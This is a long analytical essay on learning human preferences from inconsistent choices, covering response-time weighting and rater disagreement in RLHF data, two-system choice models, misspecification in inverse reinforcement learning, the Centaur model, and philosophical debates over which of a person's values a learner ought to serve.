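Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to find the average preference of raters who disagree. In their version of the evidence-threshold model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in utility. Suppose the threshold is 1, 90 per cent of raters prefer A by 0.2, and 10 per cent prefer B by 3. Raters choose A 54 per cent of the time, so Bradley-Terry training scores A higher, even though average utility favours B by 0.12. This can't be inferred from choices alone, but response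 times help because the raters who prefer B answer about three times as fast as the rest.

Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the raters' average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once. The method worked on simulated data and on an existing set of choices between sooner and later payments. The main proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold, though, so a cautious rater who always answers slowly would look like someone with weak preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid assuming this kind of uniformity.

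Both methods add a measurement but do not model a second valuation system, so a rater who has one could distort their results. Suppose a rater habitually and quickly picks the longer answer without reading either one carefully. ResponseRank would treat those fast choices as strong preferences and train the reward model to value length especially highly.

### One rater in two minds, or two raters who disagree

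Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters. Kaufmann and colleagues note that large training sets typically contain each comparison only once. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such data can reveal. If the labels for a pair split evenly between A and B, the raters may be choosing at random, may belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, or may have no preference and be picking one because the form requires it.

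Two changes to the rating task separate these cases. Asking the same rater twice shows whether disagreement between raters is lasting, and offering a "neither" option shows how often raters have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two changes together are enough to measure all three quantities in their model: the overall preference, the lasting disagreement between raters and the share of "neither" answers. The table shows the results for several groups of raters, each of which splits evenly between A and B. The last row adds a kind of rater that their model doesn't include.

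| Raters | Two raters disagree | Same rater disagrees when asked twice | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half choose B 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| None has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Each plans to choose A but has an impulse to choose B, and each system wins half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% |

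The gap between the first two percentages measures how much of the disagreement is between people. It is 18 points in the third row and zero in the last. Repeated questions can therefore distinguish raters who are each torn between the answers from raters who disagree with each other, but not from raters who choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the disagreement when the gap is small. That would be sensible for random choices, but for the raters in the last row it would hide a conflict that the developer might need to make a decision about.

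The timing of the repeat matters too. If an impulse lasts a whole session and the developer repeats the question five minutes later, each rater will give the same answer twice, and the conflict will look like firm disagreement between people.

Repeats also require many additional labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated raters, using 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated labels and 64 labels with the "neither" option.

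Rankings of three answers reveal more than pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of a group ranks A first, B second and C third, while the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly in a second group where all six possible rankings are equally common. Asking raters to rank all three answers would distinguish the groups, because nobody in the first group puts B first or last. A ranking provides this extra information because it records several judgments by the same person at the same moment.

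Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that comparisons of pairs can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Saravanan and colleagues credit the finding about pairs to Chidambaram and colleagues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that use these rankings to infer the types and train a separate chatbot for each. The earlier result, that five options can be enough to separate two Bradley-Terry rankers from pairs alone, is consistent with this because it assumes exactly two types, while the second group above has six.

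Even rankings don't show whether the types are different people. One person who ranks the answers A, B, C when planning and C, B, A on impulse would, over time, produce the same rankings as the first group. To find out, the developer would have to collect several rankings from each person and know who gave each one. A developer could give two types of people separate chatbots, but that makes little sense if both types are the same person.

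### Quick and considered judgments

The most direct test would be to have the same raters judge the same answers quickly and then carefully, and train a model on each set of judgments. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest studies show that labels depend on more than stable preferences, but they don't separate quick judgments from careful ones.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent raters were in two data sets. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is a large effect on the labels, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters had thought harder, or how a chatbot would change as a result.

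*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that secretly swapped raters' choices to see whether they noticed, and argues that people may construct preferences while answering. If so, a careful judgment might also create a new preference rather than reveal an existing one more accurately.

Raters may also deliberately give answers that differ from their own reactions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system, sometimes to teach it norms they approved of. A rater who enjoys flattery might therefore mark it down. Such labels would reflect the deliberate system more than that person's everyday use of a chatbot does.

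Changes in a rater's condition could have the opposite effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts that the longer raters work with the content, the more they will prefer answers that validate the user. It also notes that if working conditions put many raters in the same state, their errors will no longer cancel out. Nobody has yet tested these predictions, but they are the closest thing in this literature to an arbitration weight that changes during a shift.

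Such differences would affect the trained model mainly if they reversed a majority. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer 60 per cent of the time when they are hurried and 40 per cent when they have time to check it. With the same penalty as in the first example, a chatbot trained on the hurried labels would flatter 98 per cent of the time, and one trained on the unhurried labels 2 per cent. If the figures were 60 and 75 per cent instead, both chatbots would flatter almost every time.

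A good experiment would have raters judge each pair twice under a deadline and twice without one. Repeats under the same condition would show how much of the change between conditions was ordinary inconsistency. Training a reward model on each set of judgments could then show which reversals also appear in the trained models.

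## Is a wrong psychological model worse than a simple one?

Adding a second valuation system may let a learner describe a person more accurately, but it also adds ways for the model to be wrong. No choice model matches real people exactly, so a developer has to know how much the model's errors distort the inferred values. A simple model may do less harm than an elaborate one if only the simple model's flaws are known.

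### How a wrong model distorts values

A learner attributes each choice partly to what the person values and partly to how the person chooses. If it is wrong about how the person chooses, that error carries over into the values it infers. In the earlier dessert example, with β = 1, Lena's choices fit a preference for fruit of 1.4 and a pull of 2.2 towards the visible cake. A learner that applies the Luce rule to her noon choices alone infers that she values cake more than fruit by 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8. Its estimate is off by 2.2, the size of the pull it left out.

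A learner that allows for a pull still has to assume a size for it:

| Assumed pull towards cake | Inferred preference | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cake by 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | Fruit by 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.2 (correct) | Fruit by 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Fruit by 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Fruit by 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 in the opposite direction | Cake by 1.8 | 3.2 |

A correction in the right direction is better than the simple model if it is less than twice the size of the true pull. A larger correction, or one in the wrong direction, is worse than the simple model. As with the two levers, every version predicts the same choices, so a good fit can't show which is right. To find out, the learner would need choices Lena makes while the cake is out of sight.

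### When biases make values easier to infer

A bias that the learner understands can reveal more about a person's values than perfectly rational behaviour would, as Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021). They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. They started from the standard planning formula and changed one part at a time:

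| Part of the formula | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random error (the Boltzmann rule) |
| Odds of each outcome | Misjudging one's control over events; optimism or pessimism |
| Size of each reward | Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, as in prospect theory |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| Weight on the future | Steep discounting; looking only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

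The simulated people moved around 20 small random worlds. Three places in each world gave rewards, and there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew each person's bias exactly and watched up to 30 steps. After 30 steps, every bias except the one from prospect theory had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the rewards better than it did from watching a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

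A bias can help because a person's errors can show how strong their preferences are. Suppose Lena likes soup better than curry. If she were perfectly rational, she would order soup every day, whether she liked it slightly better or much better. If she makes random errors, she might order it 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second.

Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent when drivers planned three steps ahead, 44 per cent when they planned five, and 25 per cent, the same as a random guess, when they planned seven.

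This advantage depends on the bias making behaviour respond more to what the person wants. Habit, which Chan and colleagues didn't simulate, probably makes behaviour respond less when those wants change.

Chan and colleagues also let the learner assume the Boltzmann rule when the person had some other bias. This mistake did far more harm than any difference between the biases, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, suppose an app thinks Lena is equally likely to prefer the café or the donut shop. She looks only one street ahead, so she stops at the donut shop on the way even if she prefers the café. If the app assumes that she goes to her favourite 80 per cent of the time, three donut stops reduce its probability that she prefers the café from 50 to 1.5 per cent. If she does prefer the café, the app's original estimate was closer to the truth.

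The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases it beat the Boltzmann assumption even when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. But the researchers had specified roughly which kind of bias to model, and with a real person that is often difficult to know.

### How much error can a learner tolerate?

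In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small mistake in the choice model can lead to a large mistake in the inferred values. Their result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the one the learner infers.

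Such a person would be extremely peculiar. They would match the model everywhere except in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, which they would choose far more often than the model predicts. For instance, they might press the pedal to 41.37 per cent far more often than to 41.36 or 41.38. These spikes would hardly change their overall behaviour, but every action in the learner's data would fall within one. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice.

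They also prove a limit on the error, which holds under two conditions:

$$E\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here θ* is the set of parameters that define the true reward function, and θ̃ is the set the learner infers. D is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets. The first condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The second, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that the fit gets steadily worse as the parameters move away from the best-fitting ones, and the constant c measures how quickly.

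With enough data, the learner infers the values that fit best. At the true values, its model fits worse than a perfect model by D. No values can make it fit better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting values improve on the true ones by at most D. Moving a distance d from the best-fitting values worsens the fit by at least cd²/2, so if the true values are a distance d away, d² is at most 2D/c. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the inferred values are at most 0.2 from the true ones.

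The second condition can fail in a simple case, although it seems natural that making chocolate better shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. On a grid of nine squares, Hong and colleagues found that moving up was the best action when an unknown reward was below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up would then suggest that the reward is either low or high.

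A second valuation system also weakens this guarantee. Planned values affect choices only through the arbitration weight w, so c shrinks in proportion to w². At w = 0.3, the same mismatch allows a squared error about 11 times as large as at w = 1. The two-system model therefore has to reduce the mismatch by more than a factor of 11 to offer a tighter guarantee than the simple one. If the learner also estimates w from the same choices, the first condition can fail too, because several combinations of weight and values may fit equally well.

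Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on ten people playing a game where they landed a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The closer the model was to real play, the smaller the error in the inferred location, and no small mismatch caused a large error. This is encouraging, but the test was easy, with one unknown number and a series of models that led directly to the right answer.

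In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for any reward function the person might have. They prove that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while one that assumes the Boltzmann rule tolerates some. With unlimited data, the Boltzmann learner correctly identifies the best course of action for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action most often and each of the others at least occasionally. It also ranks all the other courses of action correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, though the learner may have the wrong β.

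This result shows where a simple model is good enough. Suppose Lena likes curry best, salad second and soup least, but orders curry 50 per cent of the time, soup 40 per cent and salad 10 per cent, because soup is an old habit. A learner that uses the Luce rule will correctly recommend curry, but if the curry sells out, the learner will wrongly recommend soup over salad. If her habit were strong enough to make soup her most frequent order, the learner would recommend soup even when curry was available.

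The learner also has to know the discount factor, which is how much less the person values a reward for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action identically, to 1. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error can reach about 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what happens after each action.

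Suppose Lena has a discount factor of 0.9 and doesn't care whether she passes through a certain shop. The learner assumes a factor of 0.91. A reward function that gives her 91 for entering the shop and takes away 100 one step later fits her indifference, since 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. But at her real discount factor, this function makes a visit worth 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 fits her indifference just as well and makes a visit worth 1,000 at her real discount factor.

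Few learners would choose such a strange reward function if a simpler one fitted, so the theorem shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out implausible reward functions in advance, but this fails if the true one is excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this problem and the ambiguity that remains even when the model is right.

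Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' reassuring result because real data rarely single out one reward function, and because nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. The two teams also disagree about what a large error is. Suppose one person prefers soup to curry by 0.001 and another prefers curry by the same amount. Hong and colleagues' measure treats these preferences as nearly identical, while Skalse and Abate's treats them as opposites, even though confusing them would hardly matter to someone choosing lunch. Cases like this, in which people behave almost identically because they hardly care, are enough to prove Skalse and Abate's broadest theorem, that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards has this kind of robustness.

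### Learning the biases from data

If the right bias is hard to guess, a neural network might be able to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people moving around grids with rewards on seven squares. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this kind of learning can't work without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks.

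They then tried two ways to start the learner. In one, it first saw 7,000 tasks with known rewards, which showed it how the person planned. In the other, it started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table compares these methods with several alternatives for two of the twelve simulated people. The reward columns show how much the learner would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The action columns show how many of the person's moves it predicted after the walls of the grid had moved.

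| Learner | Perfect planner: reward | Perfect planner: actions | Noisy planner: reward | Noisy planner: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect choices | 98 | 26 | 9 | 24 |
| Network, assumes perfect choices | 87 | 61 | 9 | 57 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 74 | 60 | 91 | 61 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87 | 62 | 91 | 61 |
| Network, starts near perfect and adjusts | 89 | 64 | 91 | 61 |
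| Network, no starting assumption | 3 | 72 | 3 | 67 |

The network with no starting assumption predicted people's moves best and inferred their rewards worst. Its reward score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had nothing to do with the person whose moves it was given. The planner part of the network could account for the behaviour by itself. The exact calculation recovered nearly all of the reward from the perfect planner's moves but predicted only a quarter of them. The prediction scores are partly misleading because several moves are often equally good. Even so, a developer who chose the model with the best predictions would have chosen the one that inferred rewards worst.

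Learning the biases helped. Across all twelve people, the learner that saw known rewards earned 90 per cent of the maximum and the one that started near perfect earned 86, compared with 80 for assuming Boltzmann choices and 67 for assuming perfect ones. The largest gains came from noisy hyperbolic discounters, whose choices resemble Lena's at the donut shop. For those who don't foresee their own temptation, the learner with known rewards earned 98.5 per cent and the Boltzmann assumption 77. But the neural network only approximates planning, and when it watched a perfect planner it lost about 11 points compared with exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

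An algorithm that learns real people's preferences would need something like Gillan and colleagues' coin game, in which the experimenter decides what each coin is worth. It would also have to assume that people plan in a coin game as they do in a canteen, which is doubtful because how much people rely on planning varies with the situation.

### Predicting choices without knowing values

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, modelled human choice using far more data. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and rewrote them as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's responses. They trained the resulting model, Centaur, on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest.

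On average, Centaur gave people's actual responses a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, which I calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.)

Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment. It also did better than them on a version of the two-step task that was not in its training data, which had a cover story about magic carpets. When Centaur played the two-step task by itself, its simulated players ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, much as people do.

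None of this shows what people want. Centaur gives a probability for each possible response but doesn't separately estimate how much the person values each outcome. Even if it predicted Lena's dessert choices perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether she chooses cake at noon because she prefers it then or because she gives in to temptation.

A preference learner might still use Centaur as its choice model by describing several possible sets of preferences in words, asking Centaur what a person with each set would choose, and seeing which predictions best match the real person's choices. This would work only if Centaur's predictions depend on the descriptions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a test close to this, in which Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed Centaur's multiple-choice questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A model that understood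 the task would choose A, but Centaur kept giving the answers that fit the original questions. Ding compares it to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers.

Other critics question how closely Centaur resembles a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had it play whole experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. This is harder than predicting the next choice from a real person's history, because small errors can build up. The paper concludes that Centaur isn't yet ready to stand in for human participants. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that nobody has tested people on the text-only versions of the experiments that Centaur sees,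 so we don't know whether they would respond as they did to the originals. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour.

Supporters see a more limited use for such models. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using them to generate artificial data for new experiments, as long as researchers keep checking the results against real people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the *Nature* version of the Centaur paper, the team used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule was much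 worse than Centaur at predicting choices. The team then examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two rules predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

This model is better for preference learning because a developer can see its parts and ask which of them reflect what the person cares about. Centaur shows how much of the behaviour a good model should be able to predict. The developer still needs an assumption from outside the data to decide that trust in an expert reflects a value and the pull of a visible cake does not.

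### When a second system helps

For the weighted sum, simple algebra shows when a second system is worth adding. Let M be one option's lead over another under planning, H its lead under stored values, and w the true weight on planning. A learner that uses the Luce rule takes the combined lead for M, so its error is (1 − w)(H − M). If a two-system learner knows H but assumes a weight of ŵ, its error is

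$$\left(1 - \frac{w}{\hat{w}}\right)(H - M)$$

The simple learner is the special case ŵ = 1. Any assumed weight between the true one and 1 therefore gives a smaller error than the simple model. Assuming too little planning is riskier, and gives a larger error once ŵ falls below w/(2 − w):

| True weight on planning | Two-system model is better if the assumed weight is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
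| 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |

Even a rough guess at how much weight a person gives to planning improves on the simple model if that person acts mostly out of habit. The guess helps little if they mostly plan, and a modest underestimate does harm. An app that assumed a weight of 0.39 for everyone, the median in Daw and colleagues' experiment, would do better than the simple model for anyone whose true weight was below 0.56. That includes roughly seven in ten of their participants, though weights measured in the laboratory may not apply to choices about lunch.

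The learner also has to know the person's habits. An error in H shifts the inferred planned lead by (1 − ŵ)/ŵ times that error, which is about a ninth of it when ŵ is 0.9 but 2.3 times it when ŵ is 0.3. So the more a person relies on habit, the more accurately the learner needs to know their history.

The second system is most useful just after something changes, when the learner has the least data about the change. If Lena's stored values agree with what she wants now, both models are right on average and the second system only adds noise. Suppose that w is 0.6, β is 1, she chooses each option about half the time, and the two-system learner has the correct weight and history. It needs about 11 choices to become more accurate than the simple one if H and M differ by 2, and about 180 if they differ by 0.5. With the learning rate from the earlier soup example, the gap between the stored and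 planned values of the new soup starts at 5, then falls to about 1.9 after nine bowls and to 0.5 after 22.

A developer can often avoid choosing an exact weight by trying a range of plausible ones. If they all lead to the same recommendation, the exact weight doesn't matter. In the dessert example, any pull above 0.8 means that Lena prefers fruit, so a pull of 1 and a pull of 4 lead to the same recommendation. If the plausible range includes values on both sides of 0.8, the app should hide the cake for a few days or ask her.

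## Which system's values should the learner serve?

Suppose a learner knows how much weight Lena gives to planning, what her habits are, and how much each option is worth to each system. It can predict and explain her choices, but it still has to decide which of her values to act on.

Take her Friday lunches. On Sunday evenings, Lena plans to eat fruit at her desk on Friday because she wants to lose weight. On Friday, her colleague Omar waves to her from the canteen. He would otherwise eat alone, and she has joined him for cake nearly every Friday for two years. The learner has found these values:

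| Friday lunch | Planned value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit at her desk | 6 | 4 |
| Cake with Omar | 5 | 8 |

If she gives planning a weight of 0.4, the combined values are 4.8 for the fruit and 6.8 for the cake with Omar. With β = 1, she joins him 88 per cent of the time. Her app could help her keep to her plan by ordering the fruit on Sunday, or it could reserve the usual table. A more accurate model would better predict whether she will join Omar, but it would not show whether joining him is good for her. The recommender models that serve System 2's values assume an answer to that question.

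### The case for planning

In 2012, Muehlhauser suggested that people might have a "hidden" utility function, which would show in their choices if habits and Pavlovian responses did not also influence those choices. He hoped this would help with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

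The argument is that working out the consequences of every action takes too much computation, so animals evolved less demanding ways to estimate what is worth doing. On this view, habits and Pavlovian responses are rough approximations to what full planning would recommend, and people who thought about it would reject them in favour of planning.

Some animal behaviour fits this picture well. Habit can keep an animal pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, as the devaluation tests showed. If an experimenter makes food move away when an animal approaches and come closer when it retreats, the animal still approaches. Few people would want an assistant to serve impulses like these.

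Muehlhauser was tentative, and said that nobody yet knew whether the planning system uses anything like a coherent utility function. The fitted "deliberate" system preferred 7 guilders after one week to 10 guilders after seven weeks, which suggests that a consistent ranking would not guarantee good judgment either.

His argument is less convincing for Lena's lunches. An approximation based on long experience can be more accurate than a calculation that starts from a bad forecast. Her stored value of 8 reflects about a hundred lunches with Omar, but the planned value of 5 is a guess she makes on a Sunday while thinking about her weight. If the lunches really have been worth 8 to her, her habit is right. When the canteen changed its soup, her plan was right because her stored value was out of date. A learner that always follows planning will therefore sometimes follow the system with worse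 information.

Muehlhauser's post originally quoted Yudkowsky as welcoming the theory like an "enormous gift basket", but Yudkowsky objected that he had found it suspiciously convenient. He expected that if designers kept only the system with the coherent utility function, somebody would gleefully point out that "love and friendship were actually in the other two".

The evidence on valuation systems doesn't suggest that friendship belongs to just one of them, since planned and stored values can both be estimates of the same enjoyment. But Lena joins Omar without thinking about it, and she might not mention him if someone asked what she wanted from the week. A learner that counted only planned values would therefore record two years of kindness as lapses.

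One commenter on the post pointed out that natural selection has acted only on the combined output of the systems, so there is no reason to trust any of them in isolation. Another noted that wanting something differs from liking it, so we could end up in a world that we want now but won't enjoy. Muehlhauser replied that, on reflection, people would want their minds to make them enjoy getting what they want. But a learner has to serve people whose minds don't work that way.

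The distinction has some support from neuroscience. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites work by Berridge showing that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Lena might want the cake more than she enjoys it, and enjoy Omar's company more than she expects to. Her stored value of 8 would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because the signal that trains a habit may not match how pleasant the lunches were.

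### Judging by choices alone

Economists have tried to define what is good for a person who chooses inconsistently without making claims about hidden values. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better than y for someone if that person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this relation can't form a cycle, however erratic the choices. If it did, each option in the cycle would rule out the next, and the person could not choose any of them from a menu of exactly those options. But people always choose something from a menu, since taking nothing also counts as a choice.

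Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing, the order of the menu or the default. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a friend chooses a car for you, its color stays the same, but your being in the heat of the moment no longer affects the choice.

Under this test, the timing of Lena's choice counts as a circumstance. She chooses the fruit on Sunday and the cake with Omar on Friday, so neither lunch is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because it is further from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is near. They conclude that we cannot tell from the choices alone which one to trust.

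A preference learner would have to adapt their criterion, because under the Luce rule every option has some chance of being chosen. With enough data, Lena would choose everything at least once, and the criterion would not rank any two options. A learner could instead call one option better if she chooses it more than half the time in every circumstance. This version can't rank options in a cycle either, as long as her choices follow the Luce rule within each circumstance.

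The criterion becomes more useful if the learner can disregard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out those in which the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only left, although traffic comes from the right. The learner should not infer from this that the visitors want to be hit.

They also count cases where someone learns from experience more slowly than the available information allows. Lena's orders of the new soup are an example, since a colleague had already told her what it tasted like. A learner that models several systems could help here by identifying the choices that came from outdated stored values.

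The Friday lunches are different because Lena knows what she is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's forecasting system malfunction near drug-related cues, so judgments about an addict's welfare should rely on choices made away from those cues. To dismiss Lena's Friday choices on the same grounds, we would have to show that Omar's wave distorts her forecast of the lunch, not just that it makes her want to go.

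In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira describes a stricter approach that relies only on choices people make after rational deliberation. It would discard Lena's Friday choices because she makes them without deliberating. That is hard to justify, since many people would be sorry to learn that their friends had to deliberate before sitting down with them.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

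Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, a method known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Muehlhauser's hidden utility function is similar, with the planning system as the agent and the other systems as the shell.

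Some researchers doubt that removing people's mistakes would reveal consistent preferences. In one experiment they describe, students who had been given a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first group valued the mug too highly or the second group valued it too little.

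Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is identical to Joe except that he has perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But facts and logic may not determine how to weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, and he feels the same inclination as Joe to take whatever is at the front, he can act on it without making an error in reasoning. So his choices could depend on the display even if he makes no mistakes.

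They also reject the idea that System 2 is the rational agent. It evolved later than System 1 and seems to serve mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty. There is little reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

The planning system has a similar gap. The formula for planned values adds up the rewards of predicted outcomes, but it takes the size of each reward, R, as given. To compare Lena's health with Omar's company, the system needs an exchange rate between them. If that rate depends on what Lena is paying attention to, she has one set of planned values on Sunday and another on Friday, and choosing to serve the planning system doesn't tell the learner which set to use.

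The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that some cases are clear. If a man generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he prefers fruit without imagining a rational agent inside him. In ‘On the Econ within’, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer with a more detailed case, in which Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to buy it, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit.

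Lena could also regret either choice. On Saturday morning she might step on the scales and wish she had stayed at her desk, but if she had, she might have spent Friday afternoon feeling bad about Omar. A learner that used regret to find her true preference would get an answer that depended on when it measured her regret.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) defends a way to purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. It defines people's purified preferences as the ones they would have if they met consistency requirements that they themselves accept, so no part of the brain has to contain these preferences already. This answers the psychological objection, but people can usually become consistent in more than one way. Lena could become consistent by sticking to her plan or by planning to join Omar.

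The statistician Leonard Savage had to resolve a conflict between his own preferences. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and this combination violates his own theory of rational choice. After redescribing the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, he changed his mind about the second pair. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency.

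They accept that people make mistakes, and that somebody who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made one. A sensible learner would require evidence of a mistake beyond the inconsistency itself. A London School of Economics blog post also argues that inconsistent choices may reflect different but equally permissible trade-offs unless there are specific grounds, such as a false belief, for thinking that one of them is wrong. By that standard, Lena's soup orders count as a mistake but her Friday lunches don't.

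Designers can still use a single utility function for convenience. Infante and colleagues compare this to an economist who maps unemployment and has to assign one address to a person with two homes. The economist doesn't claim to have discovered the person's real home. Similarly, an app could store one number for each lunch as long as its designers didn't mistake the numbers for Lena's true preferences.

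### Beyond a ranking of outcomes

The arguments so far mostly treat a person's values as a ranking of outcomes that one system might get right. Sotala thinks a ranking leaves out too much. He describes a test in which children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, then receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray of five even though they understand the rule. A learner that relied on their choices would infer that they want fewer treats.

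Sotala proposes that values are concepts that people have learned to associate with good or bad feelings. Each concept groups together situations that were rewarding in the past, and people come to care about the concept for its own sake. After two years of lunches, Lena might have a warm feeling about keeping Omar company, and another about being healthy. The strength of such feelings depends on the situation. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, for example, but want and like it when they are short of salt.

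This account gives weight to much of what Muehlhauser's proposal would discard, because the feelings build up from past rewards, much as stored values do. But it doesn't count every urge as a value. Sotala focuses on liking because he sees wanting something without liking it as closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Sotala's value learner would first find out what a person finds rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. Where the feelings conflict, it would predict which side would come to feel right as the person thought about each in turn. He accepts that the order could affect the result, so Lena's conclusion might depend on whether she thought about Omar or her health first.

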